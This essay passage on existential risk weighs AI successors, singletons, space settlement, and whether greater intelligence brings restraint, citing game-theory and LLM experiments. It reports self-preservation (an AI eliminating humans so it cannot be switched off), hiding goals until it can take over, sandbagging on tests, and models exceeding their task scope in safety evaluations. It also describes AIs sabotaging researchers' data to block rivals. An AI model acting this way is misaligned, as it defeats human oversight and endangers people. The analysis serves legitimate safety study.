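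In this model a superintelligence is one more actor. If it were no more dangerous than a biologist, adding it to a world with 3,000 of them would shorten civilisation's median lifespan by 28 days. With 30,000 biologists, the loss would be less than seven hours. Sotos also considers a machine with a 5% chance of ending civilisation each year, a figure he regards as generous. It would add as much risk as 50,000 people who each had a one-in-a-million chance of doing so each year. He concludes that superintelligence is at most a secondary concern, because biotechnology in human hands is already so dangerous that superintelligence could add little to the risk.

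That conclusion depends on how many dangerous people there already are. The 5% machine makes little difference only if the world would almost certainly have ended soon without it. Adding it to 3,000 biologists cuts the median lifespan from 231 years to about 13. With 50,000 biologists, the median falls from 14 years to seven, and with 180,000, from just under four years to three.

### A successor that disarms everyone else

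The model counts each actor only as a threat, so a new one can never make civilisation safer. But a capable successor might take the means of destruction away from others, by securing laboratories, stopping the sale of dangerous DNA or defeating an engineered virus before it spread. Suppose it disarmed 90% of 50,000 dangerous people and had a 0.1% chance of ending civilisation each year. The total yearly risk would fall from 5% to 0.6%, and the median lifespan would rise from 14 years to about 115. Even if the successor's own yearly risk were 4.5%, the total would be 5%, the same as before.

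Sotos dismisses this possibility in a footnote, where he compares the hurried creation of a benevolent superintelligence to building God and calls it "the pinnacle of hubris". But the protector in this calculation is far from infallible. The more serious difficulty is how a successor would disarm people.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes why an AI system with a strong goal of preserving itself might want to disarm us. It would need to make sure humans could not turn it off, and eliminating them would guarantee this. While it was still too weak to do so, it would have reason to hide its goals or make a deal with people, but the deal would probably last only until it could take over. Disarming us would reduce the number of dangerous actors for the successor, as in the calculation above, but for present humans it would itself be the catastrophe.

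Successors can be dangerous actors too, and AI systems can be copied by the million. If a million copies acted independently, each with a one in a million chance of ending civilisation in a year, the total yearly risk would be about 63%. If they always made the same decisions, they would amount to a single actor, and the risk would stay at one in a million. Real copies would fall between these two cases, because they would meet different situations. Similar minds also have similar blind spots, so if one copy misjudged a danger, the others would struggle to notice.

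### One agent in control

The extreme case of having fewer independent actors is a singleton, which Bostrom (2005) defines in *What is a Singleton?* as a world order with one decision-maker at the top. That decision-maker can prevent any threat to its own supremacy and control the major features of its domain, such as taxes and territory. A singleton could be a democratic world republic, a dictatorship or a superintelligent machine. Even a moral code would count if everyone followed it and enforced it on everyone else. The members of a singleton can still disagree and pursue their own goals, as citizens of a liberal democracy do.

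A singleton would have no rivals, so it would not need a nuclear deterrent. It could also postpone dangerous research without worrying that a competitor would get there first.

The drawback is that "if a singleton goes bad, a whole civilization goes bad." As Bostrom points out, a state with ruinous policies today falls behind its neighbours, loses people to them and can learn from their example, but a singleton has no neighbours. With good enough surveillance and mind control, a bad singleton might stay in power forever, which could be an existential catastrophe even if nobody died.

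Suppose that any government has a 10% chance of going bad in a given century. With ten independent states, the chance that all of them go bad is 1 in 10 billion, but the chance that at least one does is about 65%. Ten states are therefore far safer than a singleton if a catastrophe requires every government to fail, but more dangerous if one bad government can destroy everyone. If a bad singleton always means catastrophe, a singleton is safer when each bad state would have more than about a 10% chance of ending civilisation. Better weapons raise that chance, so the case for a singleton grows stronger as technology advances.

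Successors might be less likely than human governments to go bad, which would help with or without a singleton. Bostrom thinks intelligent life from Earth will more likely than not form a singleton eventually, partly because human societies have grown from bands into nation states and international organisations. But trying to create one by force could start the war it is supposed to prevent.

### Settling other worlds

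Spreading across many settlements can protect a civilisation without a single ruler. Kovic (2021) notes in *Risks of space colonization* that researchers have for decades studied permanent settlements beyond Earth as a strategy for long-term human survival. A civilisation on one planet needs its yearly risk to keep falling to last indefinitely, but one that keeps founding settlements may not need that decline.

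Suppose that each settlement founds another once every 1,000 years on average, and that a disaster destroys each settlement once every 10,000 years on average, independently of the others. If b is the rate at which a settlement founds new ones, d the lower rate at which disasters destroy it, and s the number of settlements at the start, the chance that the whole civilisation ever dies out is

(d ÷ b)ˢ

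The chance that the civilisation eventually dies out is 10% starting from one settlement, 1% from two and 1 in 10 billion from ten. Although no single settlement becomes safer, the civilisation will probably last as long as there are places to settle.

A civilization's chance of lasting indefinitely by spreading to many settlements depends on disasters striking those settlements independently. Even a small, constant yearly risk of a disaster that reached every settlement would reduce that chance to zero. An infection carried by settlers' ships might be such a disaster, and critics of space settlement believe that war would be another.

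Torres (2018), in *Why we should think twice about colonizing space*, concludes that colonising the universe could make the annihilation of the human race more likely. The argument draws on the philosopher Thomas Hobbes, who held that people with no common power over them live in constant fear of one another. Settlers on distant worlds would diverge into many posthuman species, each with its own culture, politics and religion. No government could police them across such distances, so each would have reason to fear the others and strike first. The political scientist Daniel Deudney has also warned of wars between settled worlds.

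Cirkovic (2018), in *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, calls this Hobbesian picture "largely flawed and unpersuasive". He sees a real risk that people will take such arguments too seriously and delay or prevent human flourishing in space.

The distances that would make settlements hard to govern would also make them hard to conquer. If wars destroyed settlements nine times as often, the rate of destruction (d) would be 90% of the rate at which new settlements appear (b). The chance that a civilisation with ten settlements eventually dies out would then rise from 1 in 10 billion to about 35%. With a hundred settlements, it would be only about 1 in 38,000. Wars would make extinction certain only if they destroyed settlements as fast as new ones appeared, or reached all of them at once. A weapon that copied itself and travelled as fast as the settlers might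 do that, so Torres's fear is not absurd, but the existence of many hostile species is not enough to justify it.

This calculation concerns the survival of Earth-originating intelligence. If one posthuman species exterminated the others in a war, that intelligence could flourish even though *Homo sapiens* was extinct. Dispersal protects those who disperse, and ordinary humans might not be among them.

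Dispersal also conflicts with single control. Bostrom observes that a world government on Earth would not be a singleton if independent space colonies were within reach. A civilisation that wanted both kinds of protection would have to unite before it spread, and then keep distant settlements loyal to the same values for millions of years. That might be easier for AI systems, which could send out copies of themselves, but only if their goals stayed the same.

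### Why an AI system might refuse to improve itself

Keeping goals the same from one generation to the next is harder when the next generation is more capable. People who build successors risk losing control of them, and successors who built something still more capable would face the same risk. In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, the law professor Salib (2024) argues that most AI systems able to improve themselves would therefore have good reason not to. He writes of their fears and reasons, but says readers can take these words as metaphors for how a system that pursues goals would act.

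The usual argument that advanced AI is dangerous has three premises: that a highly capable system can have any goal, that almost any goal gives it reason to gather resources and avoid being shut down, and that it is hard to make its goals match its builder's. None of them requires the builder to be human. In Salib's example, an AI that makes paper clips builds a stronger AI to collect steel. The steel collector begins dismantling the hardware that runs the paper clip maker, and destroys the paper clip maker when it tries to intervene.

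An AI system might not avoid this by passing on its objective function, the formula that scored it during training, because systems often learn goals that merely accompanied the reward. Salib describes an AI that researchers trained to open locked chests, each of which used up a key. There were always more chests than keys during training, so every key was useful. When the researchers gave it twice as many keys as chests, it still collected all the keys before opening the last chest, although half were useless.

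The paper clip AI might likewise have learned to value bending metal into clips. Its successor, trained with the same formula, might discover that casting is more efficient and come to value that instead. It would make more clips but do less of the bending that the first AI valued. To pass on its actual goal, the first AI would need to find that goal among billions of numerical settings, which Salib says is one of the main obstacles for humans too. Making exact copies might not solve the problem, because an AI that valued only the metal it bent itself would regard each copy as a competitor.

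Whether an AI system refuses to improve itself would depend on the order in which it acquired three abilities: seeing the danger, improving itself and aligning the improved system. Salib expects the easiest to come first. Most people can understand why a more capable AI might be dangerous, few can improve the best systems, and nobody has solved alignment. He therefore expects AI systems to see the danger before they can improve themselves, and to wait until they know how to align their successors. He predicts that progress would level off for a time at roughly human ability, "at least if AIs have their way".

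Salib also thinks that AI systems could hold one another to this restraint more easily than people can, for example by letting others inspect their code. In a shorter version published online, he suggests that AI systems might even stop humans from building dangerous systems by corrupting researchers' data or adding bugs to their programs.

### Reasons it might go ahead

Commenters on Salib's shorter version objected that a system could become more capable without building a new mind. It could run on faster processors, improve itself in small steps and check each one, or make temporary copies that it deletes after each task. Salib accepts that some changes are safer, but expects them to bring smaller gains. He also doubts that a system could simply undo a bad change, because the altered system would try to keep its new goals.

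*Friendly Artificial Intelligence* (2014) uses a human comparison to explain why a system would try to preserve its goals. Most people would accept a brain implant that only improved their memory, but few would accept one that raised their IQ and also made them want to kill their loved ones. A strong aversion to self-improvement might not hold a system back for long, since *AI Risk Skepticism, A Comprehensive Survey* (2023) includes the reply that a machine with such an aversion could look for ways to get the same benefits without triggering it.

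A system that cared only about its goal might also gamble on a successor when a person would not. Suppose it has a 10% chance of achieving its goal as it is. It could build a successor that has a 50% chance of sharing the goal and, if it does, a 90% chance of achieving it. Building the successor raises the chance of success from 10% to 45%, even if the original is destroyed. A system that already had a 95% chance of success should refuse the same gamble. Salib's argument is therefore strongest for a system that is already secure, and weakest for one that has rivals or expects humans to shut it down.

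For now, people decide whether to build more capable AI systems. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) points out that AI already contributes to its own improvement, but that humans choose which algorithms from Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve to use and check the computer chips that AlphaChip designs. AI systems have quickly become better at cyberattacks since Salib wrote, so there is no sign yet of a pause in that field. This does not refute his prediction, because the companies that build these systems do not ask for the systems' consent.

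### Control down the chain

If successors build their own successors, each generation has to control the next. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026) calls it "oversight loss" when supervisors can no longer reliably detect, limit or reverse a system's harmful behaviour. One possible cause is that a self-improving system gains ability faster than people can learn to supervise it.

Tests are a weak safeguard against harmful successors. Models can deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous abilities while keeping those abilities, and hidden harmful behaviour can survive standard safety training. Errors can also accumulate. If an attacker plants something harmful in a system's training data, memory or tools, the system may build it into later versions of itself. But these findings concern single systems or single steps from one system to the next, and nobody has observed control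 passing down a long chain of increasingly capable systems.

If each generation has a 99% chance of passing on its goals intact, the chance that the original goals survive 100 generations is about 37%. As with the yearly risk, a constant chance of failure eventually brings the chance of survival close to zero, so the chance of failure has to keep falling if the goals are to last. It might, because each builder is more capable than the last. But the system it has to control is more capable too, and the gap between them may matter more than the builder's own ability. Smaller steps would narrow the gap, but there would be more of them. Ten small steps would be safer than one large step with a 20% risk if each carried a 1% risk, but not if each carried a 3% risk.

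Present humans would lose if any generation lost control of its successors. Even if the first successors were devoted to protecting us, their own successors might not be. Such a failure matters less for Earth-originating intelligence as a whole, provided that the new generation can survive and makes something worthwhile of the future. Many generations could lose control of their successors without civilisation dying out.

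A singleton could end the chain of successors by not building a stronger one, since nobody else would be able to. Rival successors would each have to trust the others to stop too, and nuclear states have not managed to trust one another even though inspectors can count their weapons.

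## Whether greater intelligence brings restraint and cooperation

Rival successors could agree to stop building stronger systems only if they wanted to stop and trusted one another to keep the agreement. Greater intelligence would not obviously give them that desire or that trust.

People who empty a lake of fish may have misjudged how fast the fish breed, which is a failure of problem-solving. They may have known but not cared who would go hungry next year, and so lacked the will to avoid harm. Or they may have known and cared but expected their neighbours to take whatever they left, because the village could not enforce an agreement. A more intelligent village would not misjudge how fast the fish breed. Philosophers disagree about whether it would also care more, and economists have tested whether more intelligent people cooperate more.

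### Cleverer before kinder

Persson and Savulescu claimed in 2008 that causing great harm is much easier than doing an equal amount of good. Science puts the means of mass killing into more and more hands, and they worried that cognitive enhancement would speed science up. Among billions of people, a few will want to use those means unless moral enhancement reaches almost everyone, which is not yet possible and is unlikely to be soon. Until it is possible, they conclude, scientific progress is in one respect for the worse, and faster progress is worse still.

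Persson and Savulescu think technology has become dangerous because human moral feelings evolved in small groups whose members knew one another and whose tools affected only their surroundings, but people now live in huge societies with weapons that can reach everyone. The two philosophers consider altruism and a sense of justice the core of morality, think both have a biological basis, and want research into drugs or genetic methods that would strengthen them.

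The danger depends on how many people are both willing and able to cause a catastrophe. Suppose one person in a million would end civilisation if they could, and one in 10,000 could. If the two traits are unrelated, a world of eight billion people contains on average 0.8 who have both. If enhancement raises the share who could do it to one in 100, the number rises to 80. Moral enhancement would then have to change the minds of 99% of the willing to bring the number back to 0.8. This arithmetic supports Persson and Savulescu, but it leaves out the defensive uses of greater ability, which their critics emphasise.

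### Whether harming is easier than helping

Persson and Savulescu gave the example of the gunman who killed 32 people at Virginia Tech in 2007, most of them within minutes. They wrote that people can almost never save 32 lives in so short a time. The philosopher John Harris calls this claim absurd in *Moral Enhancement and Freedom* (2010). In 2009 a passenger and the cabin crew overpowered a man who was trying to set off a bomb on an airliner approaching Detroit with 290 people on board. Governments can vote within minutes to pay for vaccines or famine relief that save far more lives.

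Persson and Savulescu reply in *Getting Moral Enhancement Right* that such rescues are very rare. Anyone with a car could drive into a crowd today, but most people never get the chance to save as many lives. That is true, but mostly because people's lives are seldom in immediate danger. To assess existential risk, we need to know whether stopping an attack is harder than carrying it out.

Their comparison with smallpox is more relevant to that question. The World Health Organization's campaign against smallpox took ten years and had to cover every country, however badly governed. Someone who released the virus in every major airport could start a global epidemic much faster. Spreading an infection also takes less medical knowledge than preventing it. English settlers spread smallpox among Aboriginal Australians and Native Americans by handing out infected blankets, but protecting people required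 a vaccine.

Harris answers that a cognitively enhanced science might produce a vaccine against an engineered virus in time. He also argues that a vaccination programme can save more people than the disease ever killed, because it protects later generations too. The second argument is a good one for the value of defence, but it has little bearing on speed, and a late vaccine would help nobody if the epidemic left no survivors.

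Persson and Savulescu's most general argument, like Benson-Tilsen's, is that wrecking a complicated system is easier than keeping it working. They compare a person's life to a house of cards, where removing one card is enough to kill, but putting one back does not secure the rest.

The comparison works less well for a species than for a person. Humanity survives as long as one large enough community does, so an attacker who wants to cause extinction has to succeed everywhere. If an epidemic has a 90% chance of destroying each of 50 isolated communities, and their fates are independent, the chance that it destroys them all is only about 0.5%. But the attacker regains the advantage if one weapon can defeat every community's defences in the same way, or if the destruction of most communities leaves the others unable to feed themselves.

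Harris adds that killing a madman who has a doomsday machine could save the world just as quickly as he could destroy it. Persson and Savulescu reply that this would not make the world safe for good, because another madman might appear tomorrow. They point out that Harris himself says nobody can ensure safety. This reply is strong, because a civilisation survives only if every attack fails. But it applies equally to their own proposal. Harris notes that they want to eliminate the risk but offer a treatment that would at best reduce malevolence.

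### Whether people who know better behave better

Harris thinks most moral improvement comes from understanding. He argues that prejudice usually rests on false beliefs about a group, which education and clear reasoning can correct. He credits education, law and public disapproval with greatly reducing racism over the past hundred years. If he is right, greater intelligence should make people kinder by correcting their mistakes.

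Persson and Savulescu agree that learning helps but deny that it is enough. Harris himself admits that people are "lamentably bad" at doing what they know they should. Philosophers call this weakness of will, and ignorance of what is right cannot explain it. Persson and Savulescu also suspect that much tolerance is superficial, and cite the mass killings in the former Yugoslavia and Rwanda in the 1990s. They suggest that weak motivation may explain why morality has improved so much less than technology since Confucius, Buddha and Socrates.

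Persson and Savulescu give the example of a direct treatment, drugs that suppress sex hormones, which can make paedophiles less likely to offend. They say that no form of cognitive enhancement does this as well. But these drugs weaken one desire, whereas a treatment that made people more altruistic in general would have to strengthen their concern for strangers without damaging anything else. Harris doubts that anyone could make such a precise change. Anger at someone who tortures a friend is a strong aversion too, and people may need feelings like it to be moral at all.

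He also worries about freedom, since "there is no virtue in doing what you must". Persson and Savulescu answer that people with a stronger sense of justice would still act for reasons, as the best people do now. In *Moral Bioenhancement, Freedom and Reason* (2016), they also defend an imaginary "God Machine", a computer that would predict people's decisions and block any to commit atrocities. They argue that it would leave people extensive freedom and that preventing harm to victims would justify the freedom lost. The machine would not make anybody kinder. It would also be an extremely capable successor, or close to one, so its own goals would need to be right.

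Neither cognitive nor moral enhancement would remove every danger. Harris cites Martin Rees's remark that a global village will have global village idiots, and that just one could be too many. Kinder people can still make terrible mistakes, and Harris expects cognitive enhancement to reduce them. Persson and Savulescu accept that incompetence matters, but say they claimed only that moral enhancement is necessary for safety, not sufficient.

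### Which to enhance first

In *The perils of failing to enhance*, the bioethicist Elizabeth Fenton argues that the proposal to slow science until moral enhancement arrives would delay moral enhancement itself. She reasons that a biological treatment for morality would require major scientific advances, as Persson and Savulescu had acknowledged, and that cognitive enhancement would probably speed these up. Gordon and Ragonese make a similar argument in *Cognitive and Moral Enhancement*, extending Harris's worry about delaying life-saving science to moral enhancement.

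Fenton also rejects Persson and Savulescu's comparison with a lottery. They say it would be almost crazy to enter a lottery with a 1% chance of losing everything and a 2% chance of a small gain, and they think science offers only a small gain because our quality of life is already high. Fenton replies that many people live with disease, disability or failed crops and could gain a great deal. She adds that leaving minds as they are would not guarantee survival either, since unenhanced people may be too slow to solve problems such as climate change.

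Her reply is convincing against a policy of waiting, but Persson and Savulescu deny that they favour one. They suggest that societies could speed up science and direct part of it towards moral enhancement. They do go further and speculate that technological development has been for the worse overall since it gave people the power to destroy all life, and will remain so as long as people cannot handle that power responsibly.

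Fenton's difficulty depends on two rates, the yearly risk and the speed of research. Suppose the yearly risk is 0.2% and ordinary research would take 50 years to find a safe, effective moral enhancement. The chance of surviving the wait is about 90%. If cognitive enhancement halves the wait but doubles the yearly risk, the chance is still about 90%. Enhancing cognition first is safer during the search only if it shortens the search by a larger factor than it raises the yearly risk. Neither side estimates either factor.

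Engineers can partly choose whether an AI system develops ability or restraint first, because they shape its abilities and behaviour in the same project. This avoids the long wait for a treatment, but restraint may still fail to keep up with ability. The engineers also have to produce the virtue that Walker assumed his posthumans would have.

### Smarter groups in repeated games

Economists study cooperation with the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose, without consulting the other, whether to cooperate or defect. Both do better if both cooperate than if both defect, but each does better still by defecting while the other cooperates. In a 2008 study, the economist Garett Jones combined many experiments in which university students played the game repeatedly with the same partner. Students cooperated 5% to 8% more often for each additional 100 points in their university's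 average score on the SAT, the American admissions test.

The correlation is between universities, not people, so something other than intelligence could produce it. Students at selective universities may be richer or trust one another more. *Higher intelligence correlates with greater cooperation*, an online post about the study, adds that differences between universities are smaller than those in the whole population. Experiments that measured the players' own intelligence had mixed results. Segal and Hershberger (1999) had pairs of twins play 100 rounds and found a correlation of 0.31 between a pair's average IQ and how often both cooperated, which accounts for about a tenth of the variation between pairs. A 1974 experiment with 150 rounds found a correlation of only 0.1, which was not statistically significant.

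Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos (2019), in *Intelligence, Personality, and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, went further by testing participants and, on a later day, having them play in groups with similar scores. The groups differed in intelligence but were otherwise very similar. In each round, two players who cooperated earned 48 units each, and two who defected earned 25 each. If only one defected, the defector earned 50 and the cooperator earned 12. After every round, chance decided whether the same pair would play again.

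*Higher Intelligence Groups Have Higher Cooperation Rates in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, an earlier version of the study, reports that more and less intelligent groups began with similar rates of cooperation. Cooperation then rose almost to 100% in the more intelligent groups and declined in the others. Since the groups started out alike, the more intelligent players seem to have learned or sustained cooperation during play rather than arrived with more goodwill.

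The researchers' explanation involves goal neglect, in which someone knows a rule and can state it but fails to apply it. In one test, people read aloud the letters on one side of a screen and must switch sides when a cue appears. Those with lower intelligence scores miss the switch more often. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player might likewise understand that cooperation earns more in the long run but still take the 50 units when they are on offer. The 2016 working paper predicted that intelligence would matter less for carrying out a strategy in games without such a temptation, and in the published results the effect is indeed strong where a short-run gain brings a long-run loss.

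Proto and colleagues also sorted people by agreeableness, which includes altruism and trust, and by conscientiousness. Both traits affected cooperation only temporarily, while the effect of intelligence lasted. This is a difficulty for Persson and Savulescu, because the more agreeable groups did not keep their advantage. But even selfish players gain by cooperating in this game, so it is a poor test of whether kindness restrains people when they could gain by harming others.

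### When there is no next round

The same payoffs show why repetition matters so much. Suppose a player can either always defect, or cooperate until the partner defects and then defect forever. The table compares the expected earnings of the two plans, and its last column gives how likely the partner must be to follow the cooperative plan for that plan to earn more on average.

| Chance of another round | Cooperative plan against a cooperator | Cooperative plan against a constant defector | Probability of a cooperative partner needed |
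|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 67 more | 13 less | 16% |
| 50% | 21 more | 13 less | 38% |
| none | 2 less | 13 less | cooperation never pays |

Even a suspicious player should try cooperating when another round is likely, but a player who cares only about the money should defect when there won't be one, whatever the partner does. Consistent with this, Proto and colleagues found that more intelligent groups no longer cooperated more than the others when further rounds were made less likely. They concluded that intelligent people's cooperation responds to payoffs and is "not automatic".

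In *Is intelligence at the root of cooperation?*, Collins quotes a passage arguing that intelligence may serve defection even better than cooperation, because defection can involve trickery and deception. But in a study by Burks and colleagues (2009), trainee truck drivers with higher IQ scores were more trusting in a game played once. One player could pass money to another, who could then send some back. Those with higher scores passed more, although a purely selfish player should expect nothing in return. When they moved second, they sent back more to people who had trusted them and less to people who had not.

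The more intelligent drivers may have guessed correctly that most people repay trust, or they may have cared more about fairness. A successor could be just as good at guessing without caring about fairness, and it might guess that humans would not repay its trust. Lambrecht, Proto and colleagues, in *Intelligence Disclosure and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, found that telling players each other's intelligence scores reduced cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, because the more intelligent players trusted less able partners less. Disclosure also led the more intelligent players to try to force the outcome they preferred in a game where both players had to settle on one of two outcomes that were nearly as good for both. Successors and humans would know that they differed in ability, and the difference would be far larger than that between two students.

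An existential catastrophe also resembles a game that people play once. Players in a laboratory can punish a defector in the next round, but nobody can punish a first strike that leaves no opponent able to respond. Nor could rivals punish anyone whose lead in AI was large enough to dominate them all. The human experiments therefore support the hope that capable successors could keep agreements about trade, pollution or inspections, where they will meet again, but offer much less reassurance about a decision that would end the relationship.

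### AI systems with something to share

Experiments with AI systems vary capability much more widely. *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti et al., 2024) describes a simulation called GovSim, in which five AI agents share a lake that holds up to 100 tonnes of fish. Each month, every agent decides how much to catch and then talks with the others. The remaining fish then double, up to the 100-tonne limit. Starting with a full lake, the agents can catch a total of 50 tonnes a month, or ten each, indefinitely. If each takes 11, the stock falls to 90, 70 and then 30 tonnes, and the fourth month's catch empties the lake.

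"Cooperate or Collapse" (2024) describes a simulation in which groups of AI agents shared a lake and chose how many fish to catch. Most of the 15 models tested emptied the lake, or ruined the shared pasture or river in two similar simulations. Only the most capable models of the time ever managed to share sustainably, and even the best kept the resource going in fewer than 54% of runs. The researchers found that weaker models failed mainly because they did not work out the long-term effects of their own catches. Agents did worse when they could not talk, and much better when prompted to consider what would happen if everyone took as much as they did.

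GovSim therefore supports the argument from management, because more capable agents understood the lake better. Curvo and colleagues (2025) reproduced the experiment with other models, including DeepSeek-V3, and found that strong models could lead weaker ones in the same group to behave more like them. All these models are far behind those of 2026, so the 54% does not show what AI systems can do now. Cooperation in GovSim is also in every agent's interest, since an agent that destroys the lake loses its own catch too.

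Public goods games set self-interest against the group's interest. In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, Li and Shirado (2025) gave each of four players 100 points to keep or put into a common pot. They then doubled the pot and divided it equally among the players. If everyone gives, each player ends with 200 points. But a player gets back only 50 points for giving 100, so each player always ends with more by keeping them.

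OpenAI's GPT-4o gave its points 96% of the time. OpenAI's o1 gave them only 20% of the time, although it is better at mathematics and science. o1 is a reasoning model, trained to work through a problem in many written steps before answering. Li and Shirado also found that reasoning models cooperated less in several other games and were less willing to punish rule-breakers. When the games were repeated, groups with more reasoning models earned less overall. This is the reverse of what Proto and colleagues found in people. Another 2025 study, *Corrupted by Reasoning* by Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, let models pay to punish free riders over many rounds. Some ordinary models kept cooperation high, but OpenAI's reasoning models struggled to.

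One explanation is that developers train reasoning models largely by rewarding correct answers, and the textbook answer for a selfish player is to keep the points. The models may have treated the game as an exam question. But Li and Shirado also prompted GPT-4o to reason step by step, without retraining it, and a few added steps cut its giving by about half. So reasoning itself, or at least the request to reason, made the model act more selfishly. In GovSim, the prompt about what would happen if everyone did the same had the opposite effect, which suggests that the outcome depends heavily on what a model reasons about.

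The 96% is not good evidence of goodwill, because GPT-4o may have repeated the polite answer that its training favoured without working out what it would lose by doing so. A system that is generous before it can work out how to profit from selfishness may stop being generous once it can.

### Simulated nuclear crises

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera and colleagues (2024) had AI agents run eight fictional countries for two simulated weeks. All five models they tested escalated conflicts in ways that were hard to predict. Some started arms races, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons.

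This experiment comes closest to separating the effects of training from those of capability. One of the five models was the base version of GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet trained to follow instructions or avoid harmful behaviour. It was much more erratic and violent than the finished GPT-4, although the two share most of their knowledge. Among the finished models, GPT-3.5 escalated more than the more capable GPT-4. On this evidence, training made a large difference, and greater capability at least did not make the models more warlike.

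Two years later, *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) tested much stronger models, with GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash playing the leaders of rival nuclear powers. At least one side used a tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapon in 95% of the 21 games, though all-out nuclear war was rare. Some models reduced the violence for a time, but none ever surrendered or gave way completely. The models often reasoned skilfully about their opponents' intentions, so their escalation did not come from failing to understand the crisis.

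The games cannot show that capability makes AI systems more dangerous in a crisis. Payne compared three advanced models, not models at different levels of capability, and the 2024 experiment used different rules. As far as the models knew, no one would die, and a game about a nuclear crisis encourages players to use nuclear weapons. People who played the same game might escalate too. Payne's most informative result is that GPT-5.2 was restrained when a game had no fixed end but escalated sharply when it faced a deadline. Cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma similarly falls as another round becomes less likely. Restraint in an open-ended test is therefore weak evidence of restraint in an emergency.

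Even if models fire nuclear weapons in a simulated war, extinction would require someone to give AI systems authority over real weapons, and the resulting war would have to kill everyone. The games show that a model that gives good advice in ordinary conversation may still make bad decisions under pressure. They don't provide a probability for the survival formula.

### What successive models did unasked

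Tests that let a model exceed its instructions come closer to measuring restraint. In September 2026, AISI reported a test in which models could take harmful actions against simulated systems outside their assigned task. GPT-6 Astra did so without being asked in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI had switched off the safeguards against cyberattacks that OpenAI adds to the released model.

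The newer and more capable model was thus more than four times as likely to do harm. But a model has to attempt a harmful action and then succeed at it, so the rate is a product:

rate of harm = chance of trying × chance of succeeding

If both models tried in 30% of runs, success rates of 21% for Sol and 97% for Astra would produce almost exactly these figures. Astra would then be as restrained as Sol but better at what it attempted. Astra might instead have tried more often. The two explanations call for different remedies, since training a model to stay within its task would reduce attempts, while securing the target would reduce successes. The difference matters little to the people harmed, though, because a successor with the same weak restraint as its predecessor and much greater skill would still be more dangerous.

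Neither explanation shows whether capability or training is responsible. Astra and Sol were trained differently, and a developer could presumably have trained Astra to be more cautious. A fair comparison would use models of different capability that had received the same training in restraint, and would count their attempts as well as their successes. It would also have to cover several generations of models, because two models are too few to show a trend.

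OpenAI shelved the public release of its next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October 2026. According to press reports, the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. This is evidence that a developer could not make a more capable model restrained on schedule, though not that it never can. It is also evidence that people can manage such a risk, because they found the problem before the release and held the model back. If successors controlled their own development, they would have to make such decisions about themselves. Salib expects that fear of losing control would make them cautious, but OpenAI made the decision about GPT-6.1 Astra, so this case cannot test his prediction.
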